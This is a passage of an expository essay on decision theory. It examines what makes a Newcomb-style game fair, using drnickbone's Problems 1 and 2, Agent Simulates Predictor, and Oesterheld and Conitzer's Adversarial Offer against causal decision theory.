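Both sides can agree that some games are unfair. The clearest example is the *Discrimination problem*, which appeared in 2012 alongside the two games in which Omega simulates a TDT agent. Box A contains $1,000. Box B is empty if Omega detects that the player runs TDT, and contains $1,000,000 otherwise. The player's choice doesn't affect what is in either box, so everyone should take both. A TDT agent leaves with $1,000, and anyone else leaves with $1,001,000.

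In another example, payment depends on the agent's reasons. Suppose that someone offers $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y. This game is fair, because it doesn't matter why the player chose X. Now suppose that the $10 goes only to an *alphabetising agent*, which chooses X because X comes before Y in the alphabet. An agent that chooses X because it wants the money gets nothing, even though it made the same choice.

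Yudkowsky and Soares discuss such games in their paper's section on the "global perspective". They imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to agents who follow EDT, or only to agents who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They concede that "no decision theory is safe" when a game punishes a procedure as such. No theory can outperform all others in every setting, and CDT's poor results in a game that punishes CDT agents are little evidence of how well it makes decisions. An agent in such a game can still choose well or badly. For example, a TDT agent that took only box B in the Discrimination problem would leave with nothing.

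### Defining a fair game

In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky calls a problem *decision-determined* if agents' rewards can depend on what they do and what someone predicts they will do, but not on what they are. He thinks people should compare decision theories on these problems. Under a later definition, payoffs in a *fair problem class* may depend on agents' choices and policies, but not directly on their algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

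The common idea is easy to write down. A game is fair if there is a single function *f*, the same for every agent, such that

outcome = *f*(action)

The agent's procedure may affect the outcome only through the agent's action, so any two agents who act alike must get the same outcome. Logicians would call this condition *extensional*, because it concerns only what a procedure returns, not how the procedure computes it. A later theorem states the condition in provability logic, a formal language for reasoning about proofs.

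| Game | Action | Outcome | One *f* for all agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | Take both boxes | $1,000 for everyone | Yes |
| Bluecomb, perfect observer | Take both boxes | $1,001,000 with blue eyes, $1,000 without | No |
| Discrimination problem | Take both boxes | $1,000 for TDT agents, $1,001,000 for others | No |
| Prize for alphabetising | Choose X | $10 for alphabetising agents, $0 for others | No |

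If the predictor is sometimes wrong, *f* can return a set of probabilities instead of a fixed sum. The game remains fair as long as the predictor makes mistakes equally often with every agent who acts the same way.

The definition separates Newcomb's problem from Bluecomb, but a defender of CDT needn't think this settles anything. Schwarz points out that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player's choice doesn't affect. If the contents count as a second input, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever they are. He therefore suspects that any sense of "depends" that makes FDT win all the fair games is tailored to FDT. But Wells's notion of equal opportunity has a similar bias towards CDT, since he defines an agent's circumstances as whatever its present actions don't causally affect. Both sides can agree that players who act alike in Newcomb's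 problem are paid alike, but they disagree about whether this makes it a good test of how to choose.

The blackmail case requires a change to the definition. An agent that would refuse to pay never gets a letter, so it never has to refuse. It is safe because of what it would do if a letter came. For games like this, *f* has to take the agent's policy as input instead of the agent's action.

So it matters how much the policy covers. If it includes what the agent would do in every other game, then the mind reader who rewards two-boxers in Newcomb's problem is running a fair game, because the payment depends only on the agent's policy. The phrase "in the dilemma at hand" excludes what the agent would do in other games.

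### A predictor that can follow only some players

*Agent Simulates Predictor*, a variant of Newcomb's problem usually credited to Gary Drescher, is harder to classify. The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and find out what is in box B. It then seems to have every reason to take both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it may be able to foresee that the agent will take both, in which case it leaves box B empty. A simpler agent that just takes box B gets the million.

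The rules don't refer to types of agent, and the game wasn't designed to punish complicated ones. But the predictor fills the box according to its prediction, and it can reliably predict only agents whose reasoning is simple enough for it to follow. Two agents might both take one box when the predictor foresaw this for only one of them. They would then receive different sums for the same action, so the game has no single *f* and fails the definition.

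Participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether to exclude this problem. One suspected that a theory could do well on it only by doing badly on others. Another replied that the problem didn't look impossible to solve, and that calling it unfair might just be an excuse for not solving it. This participant argued that if one theory did well here and another did well elsewhere, an agent could work out which sort of problem it faced and apply the right theory, and that this combined method would itself be a decision theory. The reply may be too optimistic, because the predictor would then have to predict the combined method, which is more complicated than either of its parts.

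A third participant imagined a long series of such games, in which the predictor can learn from earlier rounds. It would eventually learn to predict any agent that followed a regular policy, whatever its code. Only the policy would then matter, so the game would look fair again. But this applies only to later rounds and doesn't help an agent who meets the predictor once.

### An opponent with a prejudice

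Fairness is also hard to define when the other players respond to more than the present game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the program PrudentBot cooperates if it can deduce that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second condition lets PrudentBot take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. Because PrudentBot's behaviour depends on what its opponent would do in a different game, a strict reading of "the dilemma at hand" makes a game against it unfair. That reading seems too strict, because PrudentBot responds only to how its opponent plays.

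BlueEyedBot cooperates only with blue-eyed opponents, so a game against it is unfair. MetaBlueEyedBot cooperates only with agents that predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot, and never checks eye color itself. But a green-eyed player has no reason to cooperate with BlueEyedBot, which will defect anyway, so MetaBlueEyedBot defects against green-eyed players too. Like PrudentBot, MetaBlueEyedBot responds only to how its opponent would play in another game, but in its case the other game is unfair.

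A definition that separates the two programs therefore has to refer to fairness itself. One forum proposal defines a fair environment as a function from all the players' actions to all their payoffs. A fair agent is one whose strategy depends only on the probabilities it assigns to fair agents' actions in fair environments. A fair problem is a fair environment in which every player other than the one being tested is a fair agent.

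This definition of a fair agent is circular. Its proposer suggested ranking agents by complexity and letting each one reason only about agents of lower rank, but worried that this would exclude some interesting agents. A programmer could also cheat by building the prejudice into the way an agent estimates probabilities, so that the agent's strategy would appear to depend only on its estimates.

### Punishing whatever one agent does

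Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, the FDT agent in their examples, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, the CDT agent, might win it. Yet the game satisfies the definition of fairness, because once the copy has acted, one action leads to punishment and the others don't, whoever is playing.

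They still consider the game unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a matching game, where the punishment falls on anyone who acts like a copy of Carl. But they don't know a principled and general way to convert a game that is unfair to one theory into one that is equally unfair to another, or whether such a counterpart always exists.

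## Two boxes filled according to a simulated agent

Fiona can never win a game that penalizes anyone who acts like her copy. In drnickbone's Problem 1, the penalty for using the singled-out procedure is much milder. Players who use it leave with $1,000,000, but everyone else can leave with more.

The boxes and choices are those of Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in Box A. Omega tells the player that, before they came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in Box B if the simulated agent took only Box B, and left Box B empty if the agent took both boxes. Omega doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose, and it makes no prediction about the actual player.

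The winnings therefore depend on two choices, the player's and the simulated agent's.

| | Simulated agent took one box | Simulated agent took both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### What each player does

A TDT player knows that the simulated agent ran the same procedure on the same problem. Yudkowsky's rule in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* covers simulations of a procedure as well as the procedure itself, so the player treats its own choice and the simulated agent's choice as one. Only the outcomes in the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table are then possible. The player compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, takes one box, and receives $1,000,000.

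A CDT player takes both boxes, as it does in Newcomb's problem, and doesn't need to work out what the simulated agent did. But here Omega has simulated a different agent, so Box B is full and the CDT player gets $1,001,000.

An EDT player must first follow the TDT agent's reasoning to conclude that the simulated agent took one box, which makes it sure that Box B is full. Its own choice then gives it no further evidence about the contents of Box B, so it takes both boxes and also gets $1,001,000.

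As drnickbone points out, Omega can make the outsider's lead much larger than $1,000 by putting more money in Box A. If Box A holds *a* dollars, and *a* is below 1,000,000, the TDT player still does better with one box and gets $1,000,000, while the outsider gets $1,000,000 + *a*. With $999,999 in Box A, the outsider wins almost twice as much as the TDT player. Tossing a coin doesn't help the TDT player, because any chance it gives itself of taking Box A is also a chance that the simulated agent took Box A and left Box B empty.

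The outsider no longer does better than the TDT player once *a* is more than $1,000,000. The TDT player then prefers both boxes, so the simulated agent also took both. Box B is therefore empty, and everyone who takes both boxes gets *a*.

### Simulating a different procedure

Suppose Omega simulates a CDT agent instead. The simulated agent takes both boxes, so Box B is empty. A CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A TDT player can work out what the simulated agent did and knows that its own choice isn't linked to the simulated agent's, so it also takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

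If Omega simulates an EDT agent, the result resembles the original game. An EDT player treats its own choice as evidence about the simulated agent's choice, so it takes one box, while outsiders take both. The table assumes that no player considers itself linked to an agent that follows a different theory.

| Omega simulates | TDT player gets | EDT player gets | CDT player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
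| **A TDT agent** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **An EDT agent** | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **A CDT agent** | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Of these theories, only those that respond to the link with the simulated agent lead their followers to win less than outsiders. CDT ignores the link, so nobody outdoes a CDT player in CDT's own version. This hardly recommends CDT, since its players tie for first place only because the simulated CDT agent's choice has left Box B empty for everyone. They leave with $1,000, whereas TDT players leave TDT's version with $1,000,000.

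Even this immunity depends on what the CDT agent believes about its situation. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* argued that CDT can recommend either choice in such games. If a CDT agent thinks it may be the simulated agent and cares about what the real player wins, it has a causal reason to take one box, because doing so would cause Omega to fill Box B. An outsider could then take both boxes and beat CDT as well.

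### Fairness and disguised discrimination

Problem 1 passes the usual test of fairness because players who make the same choice get the same payoff. Omega never examines the player. Once it has filled the boxes, anyone who takes only Box B gets $1,000,000 and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. drnickbone considered the problem at least as fair as Newcomb's.

Several commenters thought this was the Discrimination problem in another form. One restated the rules so that TDT agents find the boxes arranged to stop them from getting both prizes, while everyone else finds both boxes full. Another claimed that Omega puts less money in the room for a TDT agent. drnickbone answered that Omega puts in $1,001,000 whoever the player is, and reworded the post to make this clearer. The second commenter later became much less sure of the comparison with the Discrimination problem.

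In the Discrimination problem, a TDT agent can't get more than $1,000 whatever it does, but in Problem 1, a TDT agent that accidentally took both boxes would get $1,001,000, like any other player who took both.

But the commenters had noticed a difference that the fairness test misses, because the test checks only that one function from actions to outcomes applies to all players, not how Omega arrived at that function. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the function stays the same whatever any theory recommends, but in Problem 1, Omega computes it from TDT's recommendation. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, the function would pay $1,000 for both and nothing for Box B alone.

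One commenter suggested a test that would catch this. Suppose the player had made the same choice by tossing a coin, and Omega could predict the coin as well as it predicts the player's reasoning. The problem is fair if, for every choice, the player would receive the same sum either way. Newcomb's problem passes, because the predictor leaves Box B empty for a two-boxer whether the player chose by coin or by reasoning. Problem 1 fails, because a player who takes both boxes on a coin toss gets $1,001,000, but if TDT's reasoning led to both boxes, the simulated agent would have taken both and the player would get only $1,000. The commenter soon saw that the test doesn't work for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player's choice may depend on whether the other is predicting it.

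It is harder to complain that the game discriminates against TDT if Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent, because the rules then treat the two theories alike. A reader proposed this version in the comments on drnickbone's follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* (2012). A TDT player who takes only Box B finds the million half the time and averages $500,000. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, Box B would always be empty and the player would get $1,000. A CDT player takes both boxes and averages $501,000.

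Another commenter replied that CDT makes a mistake in this game and happens to lose less from it than TDT does. The figures support this if each theory is judged by how its advice affects its own followers. If CDT also recommended one box, Box B would always be full, and CDT players would get $1,000,000 instead of $501,000. Whatever the other theory recommends, a theory raises its own followers' average by $499,000 if it recommends one box instead of two. A causal decision theorist would object that no individual player can affect what the simulated agent did, which is also the dispute in Newcomb's problem. But a theory's followers can evidently earn more than the other theory's followers and still be worse off than if they had been given different advice.

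The chances don't have to be equal. drnickbone's post gives a rough condition for the case where the simulated agent runs TDT with probability *p*. Taking one box is best for a TDT player if

*p* × (value of a full Box B) > value of Box A

With the usual prizes, any *p* above one in a thousand is enough. Omega could therefore choose the simulated agent from a varied population with only a small share of TDT agents, and outsiders would still do better than TDT players.

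### A program with a trivial difference

The commenter who restated the rules also imagined *TDT-prime*, a program identical to TDT except for some irrelevant detail, so that Omega doesn't recognise it as a duplicate. TDT-prime would take both boxes and win $1,001,000. The commenter reasoned that if such a small change is worth $1,000, the game must be aimed at TDT.

Another participant replied that the outcome depends on whether TDT-prime considers itself a duplicate of the simulated agent. Omega's view is irrelevant because it isn't trying to recognise anyone. If TDT-prime regards its choice as linked to the simulated agent's, it reasons exactly as TDT does and takes one box. If it can establish that the choices aren't linked, it takes both and finds Box B full.

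Some participants objected that if TDT-prime reasons in the same way as the simulated agent and takes both boxes, the simulated agent must have taken both as well. Another commenter answered with two programs called Alice and Bob, which differ only in a code comment giving the program's name. Each can read its own code, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. When Alice plays, it finds that the simulated code matches its own, so it takes one box. Bob finds the mismatch, infers that it can't be the simulated agent, and takes both boxes. The simulated Alice found an exact match, so it still took one box.

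If Bob can unlink its decision from Alice's because of a comment in the code, it seems the two might also defect against each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as slightly different versions of IsMeBot do. The commenter thought they could still cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each face a program that matches their own except for the name, so they run the same procedure on equivalent inputs and both cooperate. In Omega's game, Bob faces a near-match while the simulated Alice faced an exact match, so their inputs differ and their outputs can differ too.

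One reader objected that Bob was looking for excuses, because Alice and Bob either are functionally identical or aren't, and Bob's view of this shouldn't depend on which answer pays more. The reader eventually accepted that the difference lies in the problems the programs face, not in the programs. Alice and Bob can share a single policy, as Dai's numbered copies do: take one box if the simulated code exactly matches their own, and both boxes otherwise.

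*Sneaky Strategies for TDT* turns the idea into a general strategy. The player uses all its evidence to work out whether it is the simulated agent. It takes both boxes if it can prove it isn't, and one box otherwise. Omega could make this easy by revealing the simulated agent's full code. For an exact comparison, the code would have to include the agent's beliefs and values, the theorems it has proved, and any limits on its time and memory.

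Other participants suggested that the player could look for signs of simulation in its surroundings, for example by comparing the positions of the stars with historical records. drnickbone replied that Omega can simulate an environment that matches whatever the player remembers, and that these games usually take place in a sealed room anyway.

The strategy has limits even when Omega says which program it simulated, because that exact program still takes one box and earns less than everyone else. Omega can instead announce only that it picked a program at random from all TDT programs, according to a stated distribution. No TDT player whose program is in that distribution can then prove that its program wasn't the one simulated, so all of them take one box and earn less than CDT players.

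These versions also answer an objection that drnickbone raised in the original post, that there may be no single program that deserves the name "TDT". Yudkowsky hadn't written the theory out as an algorithm, and if many different programs count as TDT, it is unclear which one Omega simulated. Omega can remove the ambiguity by publishing the code, which singles out that program, or it can describe how it picked the program, which singles out a whole family. The ambiguity affects who counts as an outsider, but each program still has a matching version of the game in which others outdo it. A later proof establishes a similar result in a formal setting.

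### Simulations within simulations

Some readers doubted that a truthful Omega could set up this game. Omega tells the player that it has already simulated this problem. If the simulated agent faced the same problem, it heard the same announcement. For that announcement to be true too, Omega must have run an earlier simulation, and another before that, without end.

drnickbone replied that Omega's reputation for honesty comes from its dealings with real people, so nobody knows whether it tells simulated agents the truth. This reply is weak on its own, because a player who might be simulated would then have no reason to believe the rules. drnickbone also offered a better one. Omega can begin by warning the listener, "You may be one of my simulations", and explain what happens in each case. The same words are then true for the player and the simulated agent.

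Omega doesn't need an endless series of boxes. It can stop the simulation as soon as the simulated agent has chosen. Nobody ever opens the simulated boxes, so Omega doesn't have to run another simulation to decide what is in them.

One commenter easily wrote the game as a program that calls the TDT procedure once to fill Box B, then calls the player's procedure to make the choice. Each procedure receives the source code of the game it is playing and is meant to maximise its payoff. A procedure that simply ran this code would call itself again and never finish. One that searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice may avoid this loop. Nobody had formalised TDT, so its supporters couldn't show that it would reach an answer, but commenters pointed to formal versions of UDT that had been proved to halt and choose correctly. The regress therefore comes from some ways of describing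 the game, and a better description removes it.

Another commenter tried to defend TDT by counting the simulated agent's winnings. If that agent also receives a million, the simulated and real TDT agents earn $2,000,000 between them, compared with an outsider's $1,001,000. But Omega can stop the simulation before paying anyone. If each agent knew which it was, the simulated one could still take one box for the real player's benefit, despite receiving nothing, and the real player could then take both. Omega's warning prevents this by leaving both unsure which they are.

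### Whether everyone faces the same problem

One participant couldn't see why a TDT player wouldn't take both boxes. If Omega had simulated a TDT agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent would have taken one box. A TDT player who heard about this afterwards would face a different problem, so it could take both boxes and get $1,001,000 without its choice implying anything about the simulated agent's.

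This reasoning is correct for that game, but in Problem 1 Omega gives the simulated agent the same description that it gives the player, so a TDT player can't find a difference to exploit. After a long exchange, the participant agreed that TDT has to take one box to get the million, and concluded that the problem wasn't fair.

The remaining complaint is that the players can't all infer the same things from Omega's announcement that it simulated a TDT agent. An outsider can infer that it isn't the simulated agent, but a TDT player can't. The TDT player therefore faces, in effect, Newcomb's problem, in which it may have to choose once as a simulation and once in reality. An outsider chooses only once, between boxes whose contents it can work out.

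Ahmed made a similar complaint about Wells's coin game, that followers of different theories start with different evidence. The complaint is more persuasive here, because the outsider gets its extra information by not being a TDT agent rather than through anything it decides. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor models whoever is playing, so every player is in the same position. The extra information explains how the outsider gets its extra $1,000. It doesn't save the claim that TDT earns the most in every problem where players who act alike receive the same amount, unless somebody also finds a narrower definition of fairness. One participant thought that looking for such a definition was the most promising approach and invited proposals.

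### Becoming an outsider

If outsiders do better, a TDT player might want to become one. drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent that expected such games would rewrite itself as a CDT agent. That would be odd, since part of TDT's appeal is that its followers shouldn't need to rewrite themselves.

Rewriting doesn't help if the simulated agent would do the same. The decision to rewrite is also an output of the agent's procedure, so a simulated agent in the same position would turn itself into a CDT agent and take both boxes. Omega would then leave Box B empty, and the player would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

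Rewriting the player's code would help if the simulated agent had no such opportunity. For example, a programmer could change the code after Omega had finished the simulation, and the rewritten player would get $1,001,000. The player might also have received advance notice of the game when the simulated agent had not. But if the player knows about this difference, it doesn't need to rewrite itself. It can remain a TDT agent and adopt a policy of taking both boxes if it received notice and one box if it didn't.

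A TDT player can at least stop outsiders from earning more than it does. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* describes an agent that resolves never to let another theory outperform it. It takes both boxes, the simulated agent does the same, and everyone gets $1,000. The argument is that TDT agents that never fall behind may eventually dominate the population, which could be worth more to them than the money. drnickbone didn't know what to make of this.

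In the short term, the agent gives up $999,000 a game to deny a rival a lead of $1,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends less on the agent's decision theory than on its goals, such as how much it cares about its rivals or the distant future. A commenter added that no agent could keep such a resolution in every game, because Omega can always simulate the agent and put the money in the place it doesn't choose.

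## Ten boxes, with the prize where the agent is least likely to look

The simplest game in which Omega keeps money from a player has two boxes. Omega says that it has just simulated the player in this same situation and put $100 in the box the simulated player didn't choose. A deterministic player gets nothing, whatever decision theory it follows, because the simulation made the same choice, so if the player chooses the left box, the money is in the right one.

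This game doesn't single out a theory, since Omega simulates whoever is playing. Tossing a coin is also an obvious remedy. If the player takes the left box with probability *p* and the simulation draws independently, the player wins when the two draws differ. This happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), as with two unnumbered copies that need to act differently, and a fair coin raises it to one half. If Omega instead works out *p* and fills the box that the player is less likely to take, the player's probability of winning is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is also at most one half. No other player does better, because Omega models them all the same way.

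People face similar games without any Omega. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* mentioned a thief who guesses which combination a safe's owner chose, and guards who wait on the route they expect a fugitive to take. The commenter thought such cases were the reason decision theories have to allow random choices. But randomising helps only if the opponent can't predict the result, so a pseudo-random generator is no use once Omega has copied its starting state.

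### A buyer who expects a profit and makes a loss

A grimmer version is *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death will go to the city listed in its appointment book, which is based on an accurate prediction of where the man will be. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo.

CDT has no stable recommendation for him. The more confident he is that he will go to Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death is waiting there, and the better Damascus looks. If he decides to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better. But this instability doesn't leave him worse off, because he has no safe option.

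Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) adds the safe option of buying nothing. In its Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

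| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buys box 1** | empty | $3 |
| **Buys box 2** | $3 | empty |
| **Buys neither** | $3 | $3 |

A CDT buyer treats the contents as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and let *p*₀ be his probability that she predicted no purchase. Then

P(money in box 1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂

P(money in box 2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

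The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of them must be one half or more. The buyer therefore expects to earn at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, so he buys a box.

But whichever box he buys, the seller predicts it correctly three times out of four and leaves it empty, so the buyer loses an average of $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1). He agrees with this figure as soon as he has paid, because he then knows which box he chose and can infer that it is probably empty. An EDT agent takes this into account beforehand and buys nothing. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, so do agents who follow the other theories that recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

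Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is worse for CDT than losing a game that pays by type of agent, because the buyer could have avoided any loss by not buying. His loss also gives other people a reason to set up the game. It is therefore a stronger objection to CDT than an outsider's higher winnings are to TDT in Problem 1, where the TDT player has no better choice.

The seller can profit even if she is right less than 75% of the time. If she predicts the purchase correctly with probability ½ + *ε*, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*ε*). At 55% accuracy, for example, $2.10 is enough. A CDT buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05, but he loses about $0.055 on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, after about 2.2 million rounds, had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost.

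The buyer could avoid an expected loss by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. He would find $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But orthodox CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing the better box, so at best it rates the two equally. If box 1 always held an extra cent, the buyer might no longer be indifferent between the boxes. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes when she sees one. The buyer would then lose money by randomising, so a CDT buyer would go back to choosing a box outright.

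Some causal decision theorists require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that CDT still recommends it once the agent knows it will make that choice. Without randomisation, no choice in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. A buyer who knows he will take one box prefers the other, and a buyer who knows he will decline infers that both are probably full, so he would rather buy. Choosing a box by flipping a fair coin is ratifiable if the seller can't predict how the coin will land. But if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, he would rather not buy, so the coin flip isn't ratifiable either.

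The seller can even get the buyer to accept a sure loss. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he expects this to cost him $0.25, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

If the buyer chose a policy on Monday for both days, he would refuse to pay the $0.20, but this doesn't help when there is only one offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions over the boxes' contents and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He then declines to buy, because for each box, at least one distribution makes it probably empty, yet he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They regard the original offer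 as a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT.

### The bound in Problem 2

Unlike the Adversarial Offer, which harms a player who chooses badly, drnickbone's Problem 2 limits even a player who chooses as well as it can. This time, flipping an unpredictable coin doesn't let the player do as well as outsiders.

Omega presents ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10, and the player must take exactly one. Before the player came in, Omega simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times to find the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega chose the one with the lowest number. It put $1,000,000 in that box and left the others empty. The player knows all these rules.

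Let *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*₁₀ be the probabilities with which the simulated agent takes the ten boxes. They add up to 1, so the smallest of them can't be more than 1/10. Ten numbers that were all larger than 1/10 would add up to more than 1. Omega puts the prize in the box with the smallest probability. A TDT player runs the same procedure on the same description, so it takes each box with the same probability as the simulated agent. Hence

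P(TDT player wins) = min(*q*₁, …, *q*₁₀) ≤ 1/10

The player reaches this limit only if it chooses each box with a probability of exactly 1/10. Any other choice of probabilities leaves at least one box below 1/10, and the prize goes in the box with the lowest probability. A player that always takes the same box never wins.

With equal probabilities, all ten boxes tie for least likely and Omega puts the million in box 1. The TDT player can work this out but can't use it, because if its procedure responded by taking box 1, the simulated agent would have done the same and Omega would have put the prize in box 2. An outsider can follow the same reasoning and take box 1 without changing what the simulated agent did, so it wins the million every time, while the TDT player averages $100,000.

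With *n* boxes, the TDT player has at best a 1/*n* chance of winning, while the outsider is still certain to win. In Problem 1 the outsider can win at most about twice as much as the TDT player, but here the ratio grows with the number of boxes, without limit. With a thousand boxes, the TDT player wins $1,000 on average and the outsider wins $1,000,000.

### Replacing TDT with any procedure

The proof doesn't depend on how TDT works. Let X be any procedure that takes each of the *n* boxes with some definite probability when given this problem. Omega simulates X, finds the box X is least likely to take, and puts the prize there. A player that uses X wins with the probability X assigns to that box, which is at most 1/*n*. A player that doesn't use X but can calculate its probabilities knows where the prize is.

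One commenter pointed out that CDT might not produce definite probabilities in its own version of the game. A CDT player would try to work out where Omega put the prize by working out what the simulated CDT agent did. The simulated agent would have been trying to answer the same question about another CDT agent, so the calculation might never end. This wouldn't help the player, who can't win without choosing a box. If a programmer adds a time limit and a default choice, the procedure has definite probabilities again and the bound applies. The bound also applies to a procedure that sometimes fails to choose, because its probabilities of choosing each box add up to less than 1.

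The argument assumes that the outsider can do the calculation. The calculation is easy if X treats all the boxes alike, but may be impossible if X is a far more complicated program than the outsider.

### Why the tie-break matters

Omega puts the prize in the box the X player is least likely to choose, which keeps that player's chance of finding it at 1/*n* or below. Because Omega breaks ties by the lowest number, outsiders can work out where the prize is when the X player has done its best to hide its choice.

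If Omega instead breaks ties with a private die roll, an X player that gives all ten boxes equal probability still wins 10% of the time, but so does an outsider, because the prize is equally likely to be in any box. A commenter who couldn't see why box 1 should be special observed that, if Omega varied its choice, agents following any theory would pick at random and do equally well. drnickbone agreed that randomising is the natural answer to a predictor, and that a new "twist" is needed to defeat this strategy.

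In ordinary hide-and-seek, the tie-break would be a mistake. If the seeker looks in every box with equal probability, the hider loses nothing by always using box 1, but a seeker who learned of this habit would look there first, so the hider has to be unpredictable too. Omega can respond to any change in an X player's probabilities before it hides the prize, so only an outsider can exploit the habit.

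The problem also depends on Omega using the simulated agent's probabilities instead of a single draw. Suppose Omega ran the simulation once and put the prize in the lowest-numbered box that the agent didn't take. A TDT player could then toss a fair coin to choose between boxes 1 and 2. The prize would be in whichever of the two the simulated agent didn't take, so the player would win half the time. An outsider who didn't know the result of the simulated toss could do no better.

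### Agents with favourite numbers

One proposal for giving TDT players this 50% chance when Omega runs the simulation many times was to fix a random bit in each agent's code in advance. The bit determines whether the agent always takes box 1 or always takes box 2. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* has a version that needs no advance preparation. Each agent puts its full source code through a hash function, which turns it into a string of bits that looks random, and uses the first bit to choose between the two boxes.

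Omega learns nothing new by simulating the same program again, since it takes the same box every time. The prize is in box 2 if the program's favourite number is 1, and in box 1 if it is 2. A TDT player that doesn't know which program Omega simulated has a 50% chance of having the other favourite number and winning. An outsider doesn't know either, so it also wins 50% of the time.

This doesn't contradict the bound, because most TDT players are no longer running the program that Omega simulated. They share a policy but have different code, and each uses its own code as an input, much as Dai's numbered copies use their numbers. The program that Omega simulated always takes its favourite box and never wins.

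How well the idea works depends on what Omega simulates and reveals. The table gives the chances under the best strategy drnickbone found for each case.

| Omega's simulation | TDT player | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| **One program, code kept secret** | 50% | 50% |
| **One program, code revealed, same as the player's** | 10% | 100% |
| **One program, code revealed, different from the player's** | 100% | 100% |
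| **Many TDT programs chosen at random** | 10% | 100% |

In the second and third cases, Omega shows the player the simulated program's full code, and it showed the simulated program the same code. An agent that finds an exact match should give each box equal probability, which puts the prize in box 1. An agent that finds any difference can then take box 1 and be sure of winning.

In the last case, Omega simulates a large sample of TDT programs and puts the prize in the box they are least likely to take as a group. Favourite numbers no longer help. If half the group takes box 1 and half takes box 2, Omega puts the prize in box 3 and no TDT player wins. The group's average probability of taking the least likely box is at most 10%, so a player drawn from the same population has at most a 10% chance of winning on average. The group reaches this limit if every member chooses among the ten boxes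 with equal probability, and outsiders again take box 1.

One participant pointed out that Omega could do much the same with a single program. It could simulate a TDT agent that hasn't yet received its random bit, and let the agent receive one during each run. Over many runs the agent would take boxes 1 and 2 equally often, and the prize would again go into box 3.

### When the simulated agent sees different code

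After a long exchange, commenters found a version in which TDT players do much better. Omega picks two programs at random. It simulates the first, showing it the second and telling it that the second is the one Omega simulated. Omega then works out which box the first program is least likely to take, puts the prize there, and shows the first program's code to the real player.

drnickbone's solution gives every agent an *unlucky number* from 1 to 10, again calculated from its code. Each agent makes sure that the box with its own unlucky number is the one it is least likely to take. The prize is therefore always in the box with the simulated program's unlucky number, which the player can calculate from the code it has been shown.

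If the player has a different unlucky number, which happens nine times out of ten, it takes the simulated program's unlucky box almost every time. If the two numbers are the same, the player can't do this without breaking its own rule, so it gives all ten boxes nearly equal probability, with slightly less for the unlucky one. Its overall chance of winning is very close to

9/10 × 1 + 1/10 × 1/10 = 91%

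The player wins more than 10% of the time because Omega measured the simulated program's response to different code, so the player can take a box in the real game that the simulated program was unlikely to take. If Omega averages the simulated program's choices over many different pieces of code before filling a box, a variant of the strategy wins almost every time.

These results are impressive, but they depend on Omega presenting the simulated agent with a slightly different problem. drnickbone's original Omega says that it simulated "this problem", which seems to rule out such a difference. An Omega that wants to limit the player to 10% can either show the simulated agent its own code, or keep all code secret and sample many programs.

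### Whether Omega can measure a tie

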